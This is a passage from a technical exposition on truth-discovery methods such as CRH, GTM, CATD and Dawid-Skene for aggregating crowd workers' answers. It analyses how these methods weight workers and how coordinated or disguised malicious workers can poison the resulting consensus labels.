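A weighted vote outputs a label but does not show how close the vote was. *Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses another version of CRH, which Li and colleagues had also described. It codes each answer as a list with a 1 in the position of the chosen label and 0s elsewhere, and applies squared distance to these lists. The consensus is again a weighted mean, for example (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) for an item with four possible labels. Miao and colleagues treat these numbers as probabilities and output the most probable label.

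The coding also changes how CRH scores workers. In this example, a worker who chose the second label has a distance of 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12 from the consensus, and a worker who chose any other label has a distance of 1.32. In a plain weighted vote, the distances would be 0 and 1. Under CRH, a worker who chooses the consensus label therefore still has a distance above 0 unless the consensus is unanimous.

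### No weight below zero

No worker's *d* can exceed the total *S*, so *S*/*d* is at least 1 and the worker's weight, its logarithm, is never negative. CRH can therefore discount a worker who gets every yes/no item wrong, but it cannot reverse the worker's answers as Dawid-Skene does.

In practice, Li and colleagues divide by the largest *d* instead of the sum, so that reliable workers stand out more. This subtracts the smallest weight from every worker's weight, which leaves the most distant worker with about zero. In the example, the first reweighting gives 2.36, 2.01, 2.01 and 0, and the estimate for item 1 is exactly 10. The drawback is that at least one worker always ends up with almost no weight, even when all the workers are honest and nearly equally good. If all the workers are equally distant, every weight is zero and the weighted mean is undefined.

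The same shift shows that the choice of 1 in the constraint affects the results, although Li and colleagues write that a different constant would not change them. If the exponentials must add up to *c*, each weight is ln(*S*/*d*) − ln *c*. A larger *c* lowers every weight by the same amount, which reduces small weights by a larger proportion.

### One weight across different kinds of question

The "heterogeneous data" in CRH's name are answers of different types. Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with three databases that list the city and height of five people. The first database has all five cities right, but it looks the worst when judged by majority vote, because it matches the vote on three people while each of the others matches on four. One vote is a three-way tie, which Li and colleagues settle in favour of the third database. The heights separate the databases better, because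 the third is wrong by 10 to 23 centimetres on every person and the other two are almost exact.

CRH adds both kinds of distance together before it computes the weights. After three rounds, the three databases have weights of 0.67, 0.41 and 0.01. The first database lists the city of a man called Joe as Washington, DC, and the other two list New York. Because 0.67 is more than 0.41 + 0.01, the consensus changes from New York to DC, which is correct. The third database now has almost no influence on the consensus about cities because of its errors about heights.

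This works only if a worker who is careful with one kind of question is also careful with the others, which Li and colleagues think is often true. It also requires comparable units, so they divide each distance by the standard deviation of the answers to that item. This cancels the unit for absolute distance but leaves one factor of it for squared distance, so heights would count a hundred times as much in centimetres as in metres. Li and colleagues therefore also rescale the distances for each kind of question to the same range.

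### GTM: errors with a bell curve

GTM assumes that each worker's answer equals the truth plus a random error from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero. Each worker has one variance, σ², which is their expected squared error. The more careless the worker, the larger the variance.

If the variances were known, the best weights could be calculated directly. When errors are independent and the weights add up to 1, the variance of a weighted mean is Σ*w*²σ², which is smallest when each weight is proportional to 1/σ². For example, if one worker has a variance of 1 and another has a variance of 4, the plain average of their answers has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the first worker alone. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reduce it to 0.8, so the less accurate worker's answers still help when weighted correctly. *Empirical Bayes approach to Truth Discovery problems* (2022)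 uses the same error model and treats algorithms that are given each worker's true variance as a separate class. A requester normally has to estimate the variances from the answers.

GTM makes this estimate with the help of priors. As *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024) describes the model, each truth has a Gaussian prior and each worker's variance has an inverse-gamma prior, a standard distribution for positive quantities. The truth prior has a mean μ₀ and a variance σ₀². The variance prior has two parameters that Fang and colleagues call α and β. Calling them *a* and *b* keeps them apart from the error rates in Dawid-Skene. The program maximises the logarithm of the posterior probability, which is, up to a constant,

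− Σ over workers [2(*a* + 1) ln σ + *b*/σ²] − Σ over items (*t* − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²) − Σ over answers [ln σ + (*x* − *t*)²/(2σ²)]

In the last sum, assigning a worker a large variance σ² reduces the penalty for a distant answer *x*, but it also increases the ln σ term, which is added for every answer the worker gave.

Setting the slope with respect to each *t* to zero gives the consensus, and doing the same for each σ gives the variances:

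*t* = (μ₀/σ₀² + Σ *x*/σ²) / (1/σ₀² + Σ 1/σ²)

σ² = (2*b* + *d*) / (2(*a* + 1) + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of items the worker answered and *d* is the worker's total squared distance, as in CRH. Fang and colleagues call alternating between the two steps EM. A full EM step would also add the remaining uncertainty about each truth to the squared distances, but this update treats the current consensus as exact.

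Without the priors, GTM's consensus is a weighted mean with weights *n*/*d*. CRH with squared distance differs only in using ln(*S*/*d*) as the weights. Li and colleagues note more generally in their 2015 survey that methods derived from an objective function and methods derived from a probability model lead to similar alternating updates. The practical difference is that outside knowledge enters the first kind as extra constraints and the second kind through the priors.

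### What each prior parameter prevents

The truth prior keeps a few bad answers from producing an absurd consensus. For example, if the only reading for a street corner is 40 degrees, from a worker with a variance of 25, and the prior has a mean of 20 and the same variance, the consensus is 30. A smaller σ₀² pulls the consensus more strongly towards μ₀, even for items whose true value is unusual.

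As in the smoothing of Dawid-Skene, the parameters *a* and *b* act like imaginary answers. The update for σ² is the same as if each worker had given 2(*a* + 1) more answers with a total squared error of 2*b*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, these are four answers with a squared error of 1 each. So *a* controls how many real answers it takes to outweigh the prior, and *b* keeps the variance from reaching zero when a worker matches the consensus exactly. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) uses the same kind of prior in a closely related model for yes/no items, which treats the answers as numbers with Gaussian errors. The paper calls this model "deficient" because yes/no answers cannot follow a Gaussian distribution, but the more realistic alternative has no such simple update.

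GTM first converts the answers to z-scores by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Otherwise an item measured in thousands would dominate every worker's *d*, and no single μ₀ and σ₀² could suit all the items.

However, if the requester standardises each item separately, the program subtracts the plain average of the answers, including the lies. A prior with μ₀ = 0 then pulls the consensus back towards this average. In the four-worker example, the first GTM reweighting gives 10.4 for item 1 without a truth prior, and 10.6 with μ₀ = 0 and σ₀² = 1 on the standardised scale. The prior guards against extreme values on items with few answers, but it also restores a little of the liar's influence.

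### Workers who answer few items

Workers on a platform rarely all give the same number of answers. Fang and colleagues and Miao and colleagues write the CRH update using each worker's total distance, which favours workers who give few answers. A worker who gave one answer and missed by 3 has a squared distance of 9, while a more accurate worker who gave twenty answers and missed each by 1 has a squared distance of 20 and so gets a lower weight. Li and colleagues derived the formula for workers who answer everything, and recommend dividing each worker's distance by their number of answers when those numbers differ a lot.

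Averages remove this bias, but a worker with a short, lucky record can still get too much weight. GTM's imaginary answers help, but they are the same for every worker. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, a worker with two perfect answers gets a variance of 4/6 and a weight of 1.5, while a worker with 200 answers and an average squared error of 1 gets a weight of only 1. A stronger prior would correct this, but GTM would then learn more slowly about workers with records of moderate length.

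CATD (confidence-aware truth discovery) adjusts the correction to each worker. Like GTM, it assumes Gaussian errors with mean zero and weights workers by inverse variance, but it replaces the estimated variance with the upper end of a confidence interval, usually at 95%. The estimate is the worker's average squared distance from an initial consensus. If *d* is the sum of these squared distances over the worker's *n* answers and σ² is the true variance, then *d*/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with *n* degrees of freedom, a standard distribution for sums of squared Gaussian errors. The upper end of the interval is *d* divided by the value that this distribution exceeds 97.5% of the time.

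The table shows the effect for three workers who all have an average squared error of 1.

| Answers given | Upper end of the 95% interval | CATD weight (inverse of the upper end) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 0.03 |

The worker with 200 answers gets 32 times the weight of the worker with two, although their observed accuracy is the same. CATD in effect assumes the worst plausible variance for each worker, and this assumption becomes milder as the worker gives more answers. But the assumed variance is a multiple of the observed error, so the correction has no effect on a worker whose observed error is zero, and that worker's weight is infinite whether they have given two answers or 200.

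Easy items matter here too, because an item on which all the workers agree adds nothing to anyone's *d* but raises *n*, which lowers the average distance of everyone who answered it. The survey by Li and colleagues cites a study in which removing such items improved the results. It also cautions that these items affect the reliability estimates, so a requester should check before removing them.

### When one worker takes over

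The first GTM reweighting in the example is almost the same as CRH's. It uses no priors, and it skips standardisation because the three items have nearly the same spread. The weights are 0.19 for A, 0.14 for B and for C, and 0.02 for the liar. The estimate for item 1 is 10.38, compared with 10.41 under CRH. The two methods' results diverge over the next few rounds, most clearly on item 2, where A answered 21 and the other two honest workers answered 20. The third version in the table is GTM with *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and no prior on the truths.

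| Round | CRH: item 2 | CRH: A's share of the weight | GTM without priors: item 2 | GTM without priors: A's share | GTM with variance prior: item 2 | GTM with variance prior: A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 22.75 | 25% | 22.75 | 25% | 22.75 | 25% |
| 1 | 20.76 | 35% | 20.78 | 40% | 20.82 | 38% |
| 2 | 20.43 | 42% | 20.82 | 81% | 20.51 | 44% |
| 3 | 20.42 | 41% | 20.98 | 98% | 20.48 | 42% |
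| 4 | 20.42 | 41% | 21.00 | 99.97% | 20.48 | 42% |

CRH converges with A holding about two fifths of the total weight. GTM without priors gives A almost all of it, so the consensus matches A's answers. This removes the liar's influence, but also that of B and C, who are right about item 2.

The cause is a feedback loop. A happens to be closest to the consensus, so A's weight rises, which moves the consensus towards A and makes A look even more accurate. In GTM without priors the weight is *n*/*d*, so when A's distance shrinks to a hundredth, A's weight grows a hundredfold. In CRH the same change adds only about 4.6 to the weight, because of the logarithm. The loop can start even without a liar. If A, B and C are the only workers, A's share of the total weight under GTM without priors goes from a third to 70%, then 93%, then more than 99%.

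This follows from GTM's objective. When every worker answers every item and there are no priors, substituting the best variances back into the formula shows that GTM minimises the product of the workers' squared distances from the consensus. That product is zero if any one distance is zero, so a consensus that copies any one worker gets the best possible score, whether that worker is A or the liar. Which worker takes over depends on where the procedure starts.

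The variance prior prevents the takeover in the example because it keeps every worker's variance at or above 2*b*/(2(*a* + 1) + *n*), however small *d* is. With three items, this limits the weight to 7/4 = 1.75. But the limit rises with the number of answers, so a prior that is strong enough for a small job can be too weak for a large one. With 100 items and the same prior, a worker who matches the consensus perfectly gets a weight of 26, while a worker with an average squared error of 1 gets a weight of 1.

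Another way to avoid the loop is to leave the consensus out of the scoring. *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* (2019) scores workers by their average distance from the other workers. It relies on what it calls the Anna Karenina principle, that good workers resemble one another while each bad worker is bad in a different way. In the example, the average squared distances from the other three workers, summed over the items, are 96 for A, 104 each for B and C, and 295 for the liar. CRH ranks the workers in the same order, but these scores are computed once, directly from the answers, so a worker's good score cannot pull a consensus toward that worker and improve the score further. The paper proves that with Gaussian errors such distances lead to the maximum likelihood estimate of how inaccurate each worker is. The principle fails when bad workers resemble one another, as colluding workers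 do.

### Where the rounds end

Li and colleagues proved that CRH with squared distance converges, but only to a stationary point, where neither update changes anything, and this may not be the best solution. Suppose that two workers answer 0 for an item and two answer 10. If CRH starts at the plain mean, 5, all four workers are equally far from it, so CRH stays there. If it starts slightly below 5, the two workers who said 0 get slightly more weight, and the consensus falls to about 1.4. If it starts slightly above 5, the consensus rises to about 8.6. These two solutions score equally well on the CRH objective, and both score better than 5.

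Substituting *w* = ln(*S*/*d*) into the objective turns the sum into *S* multiplied by the entropy of the shares *d*/*S*, which measures how evenly the total distance is spread over the workers. For the same total, CRH therefore favors a consensus that puts most of the distance on a few workers over one that spreads it across everybody. This suits a crowd with a few bad workers and many good ones. If the crowd is split into two equal camps, CRH puts the consensus closer to one of them, though the data do not show which is right.

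Earlier methods for this entropy form of truth discovery had no guarantee on the quality of their solutions. Ding and Xu (2020) give an algorithm that finds a solution whose objective value is within a factor of 1 + ε of the best possible, for any ε > 0, in nearly linear time under some assumptions about the data. *Approximating Global Optimum for Probabilistic Truth Discovery* provides a similar guarantee for a model with one variance per worker, as in GTM. These guarantees solve the problem of poor starting points, but they do not resolve the case of the two camps, where both answers are equally good by the objective and at most one can be close to the truth.

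### Scatter and bias

Subtracting ten from each of the liar's answers in the example gives 10, 20 and 30, exactly the true values, while A, B and C are each off by one somewhere. GTM cannot make this correction because it assumes that every worker's errors average zero. It treats the constant error of ten as scatter, so it assigns the liar a variance of nearly 100 and almost ignores the answers. CRH also almost ignores them, by giving the liar a low weight. Honest workers can have constant errors too, for example if a thermometer hangs in the sun and always reads three degrees too high.

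Zhu, Dunkley and colleagues (2015) therefore estimate two numbers for each worker, a bias and a precision (the inverse of the variance). They developed the model for experts who label medical recordings, and it can let both numbers vary with the type of signal. With such a model, a requester can correct the answers of a worker who is consistently off instead of discarding them.

The extra parameter brings back the ambiguity that Dawid-Skene has with swapped labels. If every true value in the example were ten higher, the liar would be unbiased and A, B and C would each answer about ten too low, which fits the twelve answers just as well. A prior that makes large biases unlikely favours the explanation with one biased worker over the one with three, so choosing correctly again depends on most of the crowd being honest.

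## Why estimated weights blunt simple attacks, and where that stops

Dawid-Skene, CRH and GTM all estimate each worker's reliability by comparing their answers with a consensus built from the same workers' answers. This still defends against crude sabotage if the first consensus is mostly right. A worker who often disagrees with the consensus loses weight, which moves the consensus closer to the truth and makes that worker's errors clearer in the next round. If the first consensus is mostly wrong, the same steps shift weight to the malicious workers.

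### How the feedback separates workers

Take yes/no items, and suppose that the current consensus is right on a share *c* of them. As with two workers in the spectral method, a worker with accuracy *w* who errs independently of the consensus matches it with probability

*wc* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *c*) = ½ + ½(2*w* − 1)(2*c* − 1)

The factor 2*w* − 1 is positive for an honest worker, zero for one who guesses and negative for a liar. The factor 2*c* − 1 is the same for every worker and determines how far apart their records are. The table shows the rate of agreement for three kinds of worker.

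| Consensus right on | Honest worker, right 80% of the time | Guesser | Liar, always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of items | 74% | 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 62% | 50% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 38% | 50% | 70% |
| 10% | 26% | 50% | 90% |

If the first consensus is right on 70% of items, honest workers agree with it twice as often as liars do. Reweighting might then raise the consensus to 90% accuracy. Honest workers would then agree with it on 74% of items and liars on 10%, so the next reweighting would separate the two groups more clearly. If the first consensus is right on only 50% of items, the workers' records of agreement with it contain no information about who is honest.

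Below 50% the loop works in reverse, and the liars end up with better records than honest workers could achieve. An honest worker who errs on a fifth of the items can match even a perfect consensus on only 80% of them. Liars who coordinate without error match one another on every item, so once they control the consensus, their agreement with it approaches 100%.

### The tipping point

The starting value of *c* usually comes from a majority vote. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) describes this as a more natural and common choice than spectral methods, and one that takes less computation.

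Suppose that a share *e* of the workers always lie together and that the rest are honest and right with probability *q*. If both groups answer items at the same rate, the average share of right answers is (1 − *e*)*q*. The majority is right on average only if this exceeds one half:

(1 − *e*)*q* > ½, which means *e* < 1 − 1/(2*q*)

For *q* = 0.8 the limit is 37.5%, and for *q* = 0.7 it is 28.6%. Liars need half the crowd only if honest workers never make mistakes. Otherwise, honest workers' errors add to the wrong votes.

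Gao and Zhou prove a guarantee for a version of Dawid-Skene under essentially the same condition. The average accuracy of the whole crowd must exceed one half by a small margin, which shrinks as the numbers of workers and items grow. If the liars always answer wrongly, that average is (1 − *e*)*q*.

A calculation with 20 answers per item shows how abrupt the change is. It assumes that honest workers are right 80% of the time, liars are always wrong, and a coin toss settles ties. The last column uses log-odds weights, as in the one-coin version of Dawid-Skene, computed from the agreement rates in the previous two columns.

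| Liars among the 20 | Majority vote right | Honest workers agree with it | Liars agree with it | Right after one reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (30%) | 78% | 73% | 22% | over 99.9% |
| 7 (35%) | 62% | 66% | 38% | over 99.9% |
| 8 (40%) | 42% | 54% | 58% | 0% |
| 9 (45%) | 20% | 38% | 80% | 0% |

One more liar in twenty workers turns an almost perfect result into a completely wrong one. With seven liars, the liars get a negative weight, and with nine, the honest workers do. CRH has no negative weights, but the version Li and colleagues ran fails at the same point. It gives a weight of about zero to the workers furthest from the consensus, who are the liars in the 35% row and the honest workers in the 40% row.

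Majority voting's accuracy falls more gradually, and it still gets 42% of items right with eight liars. Past the tipping point, a requester therefore does worse with estimated weights than with majority voting.

Consistent lies can be as informative as honest answers. In the last two rows of the table, the program sorts the items into the right two groups but swaps their labels. Methods that survive a malicious majority need some information besides the answers to correct this. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) plays down this danger. It starts from the majority vote and argues that a reversed solution would probably need more than half of the labels to be wrong, which "would render the crowdsourced data uninformative in the first place", but this overlooks consistent lies.

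### How far the formula holds

The limit of 37.5% assumes that the liars know the right answer to every item. If malicious workers are right with probability *m* instead of zero, the condition becomes

*e* < (*q* − ½)/(*q* − *m*)

Suppose each malicious worker judges the item alone, as accurately as an honest worker, and then reports the opposite. Then *m* = 1 − *q*, and the limit is exactly one half for any *q*. To do better, the attacker has to know more than a typical worker, for example by having the malicious workers compare judgments before they answer.

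Guessers have *m* = ½, so the limit is 100%. They add noise to the vote but don't bias it. In Gao and Zhou's example, most workers are guessers and the few experts are always right. Majority voting then works in a large crowd only if the number of experts is well above the square root of the number of workers. With 100 experts among 10,000 workers, the vote is wrong on about 16% of items, and with far fewer experts it is little better than a coin toss. Even then, Dawid-Skene can find the experts, given enough items, because they agree with one another while guessers agree with other workers only by chance.

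When an item has more than two possible labels, liars gain by agreeing on the same wrong one. On yes/no items, two workers who both lie necessarily give the same answer. With five labels, if honest workers are right 80% of the time and their errors are spread evenly, liars who all pick the same wrong label win the vote once they exceed 43% of the crowd. If they spread their lies evenly over the four wrong labels, they need to exceed 75%.

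The formula gives an average, and individual items vary around it. With 20% liars and *q* = 0.8, a random draw of three answers gives the right majority on 70% of items, and a draw of twenty on 90%. *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* (2013) shows that a sufficient condition for majority voting to work is that average accuracy exceeds one half by a margin, which shrinks with more workers and with more items answered by each. For 100 workers who all answer everything, an average just above 62% is enough to keep the error rate at or below 5%, with high probability if there are many items. If honest workers are 80% accurate, the average stays above that level with up to about 22% liars. Majority voting often does better than this bound guarantees.

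Uneven assignment matters less if honest workers also answer items that the liars do not attack. Suppose the liars in the previous example all go to one half of the items, where they supply eight of the 20 answers, and honest workers answer items in both halves. The first vote is right on only 42% of the attacked items. But the honest workers also agree with a nearly perfect consensus on the clean half, which brings their overall agreement rate to 70%, compared with 58% for the liars. One reweighting then raises accuracy on the attacked items to 93%. If the honest workers on those items had answered nothing else, their rate would have been 54%, as in the table above, and the reweighting would have made every attacked item wrong.

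### Eight methods against workers who always lie

Tahmasebian and colleagues' comparison comes closest to a direct test of the tipping point. They kept the honest workers in the product and tweet datasets and added malicious workers who answered every item wrong, until 60% of the crowd was malicious. Honest workers in both datasets were right about 79% of the time. At that accuracy, the formula gives a limit of 37% malicious workers.

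Tahmasebian and colleagues tested eight ways of combining the answers:

- majority voting, and two versions that penalise workers whose answers conflict with other workers' (MV-Soft and MV-Hard)
- PM, which minimises a weighted distance as CRH does
- Dawid-Skene, and BCC, which adds priors to a similar model
- KOS, which estimates a single reliability per worker by passing messages between workers and items
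- LAA-S, a neural network that compresses the answers to an item into one label and learns to reconstruct the answers from it

The accuracy of majority voting, MV-Soft and LAA-S fell almost linearly from the start as the malicious share rose. Dawid-Skene, BCC, KOS and PM held up better against small numbers of malicious workers, but their accuracy fell to zero once the malicious share passed 40 to 50%. This matches the pattern in the table above, although the collapse came at a slightly higher share than the formula predicts. The malicious share rose in steps of ten percentage points, so the exact point of collapse is unknown. Some workers also answered far more items than others, so the malicious share of workers is not the same as the malicious share of answers.

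Tahmasebian (2021), in *Robust Crowdsourcing and Federated Learning under Poisoning Attacks*, scored each method by the area under its accuracy curve between 0 and 50% malicious workers. On the product data, Dawid-Skene scored highest and LAA-S second, but four of the seven alternatives to majority voting scored lower than majority voting itself, with PM last. Their advantage when few workers were malicious probably did not make up for their steep drop in accuracy as that share grew. On the tweets, which had more answers per item, all eight methods had similar scores.

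Tahmasebian and colleagues also measured how accurately four of the methods estimated the malicious workers' reliability. Dawid-Skene and KOS were the most accurate, and PM was the least. As the share of malicious workers grew, Dawid-Skene and KOS got worse at both recognising those workers and labelling items, as one would expect if the two tasks depend on each other.

In synthetic data with 20% liars, raising the number of answers per item from 5 to 30 made the attack less effective. Raising the number of items per worker from 100 to 400 made no significant difference, which suggests that 100 answers were already enough to identify a worker who always lies.

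### Two tests from 2026

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) simulated a more ordinary crowd of 12 annotators. Five were experts who were right 85 to 97% of the time, five were mediocre at 58 to 72%, and two were "adversarial" at 35 to 50%. They labelled 1,500 yes/no items, with three, five or seven votes per item, and the results are averages over 60 runs.

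The simulation compared majority voting, Dawid-Skene and an additive rule that the author had used in production. Under the additive rule, each annotator's weight starts at 1, rises by 0.1 for each vote that matches the consensus and falls by 0.1 for each that does not, within limits of 0 and 2. Another set of runs replaced the two adversaries with mediocre annotators. The table gives the share of correct labels with the adversaries present and, in brackets, how many percentage points lower it was than in the runs without them.

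| Method | 3 votes per item | 5 votes | 7 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 81.2% (4.2) | 87.3% (3.8) | 91.0% (3.2) |
| Additive weights | 81.2% (4.2) | 88.1% (3.0) | 93.2% (1.0) |
| Dawid-Skene | 88.2% (0.5) | 94.4% (0.2) | 97.0% (0.2) |

Even with three votes per item, Dawid-Skene removed nearly all of the damage, while the additive rule removed none because it gave the adversaries high weights. Their median final weight under the additive rule was 1.9 with three votes per item, which is almost the maximum. It was 1.4 with five votes and 0.4 with seven.

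Beskorovainyi suggests two causes for the failure at three votes: the consensus is wrong on a fifth of the items, and each annotator supplies a third of the consensus used to score them. A rough calculation supports this. An annotator who is right 42.5% of the time, the middle of the adversarial range, agrees with a majority of three on about 65% of items, partly because their own vote helps to form it. The figure falls to about 56% with five votes and about 51% with seven. Anyone who agrees more than half the time gains more weight than they lose, so the adversaries' weights rise unless there are enough other votes to lower their rate of agreement.

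The cap also kept the rule from distinguishing experts from mediocre annotators, since both ended with a median weight of 2.0. Running the rule over the data up to twenty times changed the accuracy by at most 0.11 points. Feedback therefore protects the consensus only if the weights reflect how often a worker agrees, not just whether the worker agrees more than half the time.

The simulation had only two adversaries, and their accuracy was close to that of guessing. Honest workers averaged 78% accuracy and the adversaries 42.5%. At those accuracies, the formula for imperfect liars gives a tipping point of 79% adversaries, but they made up only 17% of the simulated crowd.

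Wullschleger and colleagues started with labels from 20 laypeople, who had sorted photographs of easily confused animals into 15 classes. Each photograph had about five labels, and the average accuracy was 66%. The researchers replaced all the labels of up to half the annotators with random ones. They then compared Dawid-Skene with item-response models, which come from the theory of school tests and make the chance of a correct answer depend on the annotator's ability and the item's difficulty.

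All the methods withstood a few corrupted annotators, and the models' advantage over majority voting grew as corruption increased. Dawid-Skene generally did better than the item-response models when few annotators were corrupted and worse when many were. The item-response models may have benefited from their priors, which pull extreme estimates towards the crowd's average, but the experiment did not isolate the priors' effect.

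Wullschleger and colleagues call these annotators adversarial too, although random labels are a mild attack when there are 15 classes. Such an annotator is wrong 14 times out of 15 but rarely picks the same wrong label as anyone else, so even when half of the annotators answer at random, their votes do not form a rival majority. The experiment therefore tests how well a method recovers the true labels when many votes are random. It does not test what the same annotators could do by coordinating their wrong answers.

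### Lies on selected items

Most of this evidence concerns naive attacks, in which malicious workers lie or guess on every item. Miao and colleagues use such attacks only as a baseline for their disguised ones. Every answer from a naive attacker adds to a bad record, which gives the method as much evidence as possible. The feedback protects much less when a worker's record on most items poorly predicts their answers on the rest.

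This can happen without malice. Gao and Zhou describe a crowd in which half of the workers know one subject and half know another. Each worker is right 80% of the time on their own subject and guesses on the other, with a 50% chance of being right. If nearly all the items belong to the first subject, Dawid-Skene gives most of the weight to the workers who know it. It applies the same weights to the few items on the second subject, where those workers are guessing. Majority voting does better on these items because it gives the workers who know the second subject as much weight as everyone else.

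Tahmasebian and colleagues tested attackers who lied on a chosen 20% of the product pairs, or 10% of the tweets, and answered everything else correctly. As more of these attackers joined, overall accuracy rose because most of their answers were right, but accuracy on the targeted items fell. Dawid-Skene and BCC lost the most accuracy on those items, although they had been among the more robust methods against constant lying. LAA-S and MV-Soft lost the least.

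Attackers who wanted to spoil as many items as possible also did more damage to methods that estimate reliability when they answered a small random share of items correctly, because this made them harder to recognise. With a larger share, accuracy rose again, since the correct answers helped more than the extra trust in the attackers hurt. Majority voting does not estimate workers' reliability, so any honest answers only weakened the attack on it.

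A white-box attacker, who calculated which lies to tell, reduced every method's accuracy to zero with a much smaller share of malicious workers than constant lying required. A method's resistance to constant liars is therefore a poor guide to how many malicious workers it can tolerate. In the simpler targeted attack, however, the accuracy of Dawid-Skene and BCC recovered once the attackers lied on a large enough share of the items, because the methods began to detect them.

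## How malicious workers earn trust and spend it on multiple-choice items

A worker who disagrees with the others on every item soon has such a bad record that Dawid-Skene ignores or reverses their answers. Miao and colleagues studied what a few malicious accounts could do if they lied only where lying might change the result and agreed with everyone else on the rest. Dawid-Skene keeps one record per worker and applies it to every item, so the trust a worker earns on easy items also counts on contested ones.

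### One disguised vote

Suppose a malicious worker answers 100 yes/no items and agrees with the consensus on 85 of them. In the one-coin version of Dawid-Skene, each of the worker's votes has a log-odds weight of ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. An honest worker who is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39. If five such honest workers split three to two for "yes", their combined votes favour "yes" by 1.39. A "no" from the malicious worker brings the total to −0.35, and the consensus becomes "no".

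The overturned item then counts as a correct answer for the malicious worker. Suppose ten of the 15 disagreements are on items with a 3–2 honest split, and the other five are on items with a 4–2 split, where the margin is 2.77. At a weight of 1.73, the worker overturns only the first ten. The worker then agrees with the consensus on 95 of 100 items, which raises the weight to 2.94, enough to overturn the other five. The worker now agrees with the consensus on all 100, and the honest workers who opposed the lies have slightly worse records than before.

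This version assigns each item one definite label per round. Ordinary EM counts uncertain items fractionally, so the change is more gradual, but it overturns the same 15 items. If the honest workers' weights stay at 1.39, EM's estimate of the malicious worker's accuracy settles at about 98%.

Lying too often makes the attack fail. A worker who disagrees on 40 of the 100 items starts with a weight of 0.41, too little to overturn even a 3–2 split. A malicious worker acting alone needs to agree with the consensus on more than 80% of items to overturn such a split, which is higher than the honest workers' true accuracy. Two malicious workers who lie on the same item need only about 67% agreement each, because their weights add.

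Which items malicious workers answer honestly matters as much as how many. When Tahmasebian and colleagues had malicious workers answer a randomly chosen share of items correctly, Dawid-Skene still estimated those workers' reliability fairly accurately. A false answer lowers a worker's estimated reliability if it is outvoted, but if it wins, it changes the consensus that the method uses to score every worker.

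### The attacker's objective

Miao and colleagues express the attacker's goal as a quantity to maximise:

(number of items changed) + λ × Σ(α + β)

An item counts as changed if its consensus differs from the one Dawid-Skene computes from the honest answers alone. The sum runs over the malicious workers, and α and β are their estimated rates of correct answers on "yes" and "no" items. The constant λ sets how much the attacker values high estimated rates compared with changed items. With λ = 1, the value used in the experiments, one more changed item is worth as much as raising one worker's α from 0 to 1.

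The attacker chooses the malicious answers, but Dawid-Skene determines α, β and the consensus by fitting them to the honest and malicious answers together. This makes the problem bilevel, with one optimisation nested inside another. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the most damaging answers. In the inner problem, the aggregator estimates the error rates and true labels that best explain all the answers it received. To evaluate a set of malicious answers, the attacker has to work out what estimates the aggregator would produce from them.

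Two malicious workers who each answer 250 yes/no items have 2⁵⁰⁰ possible sets of answers between them, too many to try. Miao and colleagues therefore approximate by replacing the count of changed items with a smooth curve and temporarily allowing answers between "no" and "yes". They then alternate between running EM on the current answers and adjusting the malicious answers in the direction that improves the objective, and round the results at the end. This method may not find the best attack, so the damage they report is achievable but may not be the maximum.

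They describe the reliability term as a way to keep the malicious workers from being detected, but it also helps the search. The procedure holds the workers' weights fixed when it adjusts their answers, so only the reliability term reflects how a lie will damage the liar's record. When honest workers favor one answer by a wide margin, a lie has almost no chance of success, and the reliability term pushes the malicious worker to agree with the consensus. Near the tipping point, the possible change in the result outweighs the reliability term. Tahmasebian and colleagues, who adapted the attack to other aggregation methods, tried values of λ from 0 to 1 and did the most damage with values between 0.9 and 1.

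Miao and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who might get the honest workers' answers by intercepting traffic between workers and the server. Their attack still beat the simpler ones when the attacker knew those answers for only some items. The malicious workers cannot choose their items, which the researchers assigned at random in the experiments.

### Results on three datasets

For their experiments, Miao and colleagues added malicious workers to real answers from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and to other crowd data. In the smile dataset, workers judged whether a face showed a Duchenne smile, which expresses enjoyment and involves a muscle around the eyes, or a social smile. Tahmasebian and colleagues also used the other two datasets, the product pairs and the tweets (here called Sentiment).

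| Dataset | Items | Honest workers | Honest labels | Labels per item | Items changed with 27% malicious workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 2,134 | 64 | 17,729 | 8.3 | nearly 50% |
| Product | 8,315 | 176 | 24,945 | 3 | at most about 30% |
| Sentiment | 1,000 | 85 | 20,000 | 20 | at most about 2% |

Each malicious worker answered as many items as the average honest worker, and the results are averages over 50 runs. Miao and colleagues compared the disguised attack with two naive ones. In the random attack, malicious workers picked answers at random. In the inversion attack, the attacker first ran Dawid-Skene on the honest answers and then had every malicious worker give the opposite of its result.

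The disguised attack changed more items than either naive attack at every share of malicious workers tested, from 3% to 27%. Its advantage was small at 3% and grew as that share increased. On the smile data, the naive attacks had very little effect even at 27%.

A second experiment kept the share of malicious workers at 3%, which meant two workers for the smile data, and varied how many items each one answered. When the two gave 250 labels each, slightly fewer than the average honest worker, they changed the consensus labels of more than 10% of the items, or more than 213 photographs. Their 500 labels were under 3% of the total and covered about 470 different photographs. Some of the changes may have been on photographs that neither malicious worker had labelled, because a change in the honest workers' estimated error rates can alter the consensus on other items where the result was close.

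The attack was less efficient on the other datasets. Six malicious workers on Product, with up to 500 labels each, changed no more than about 8% of items. Three workers on Sentiment, with up to 700 labels each, changed no more than about 2%.

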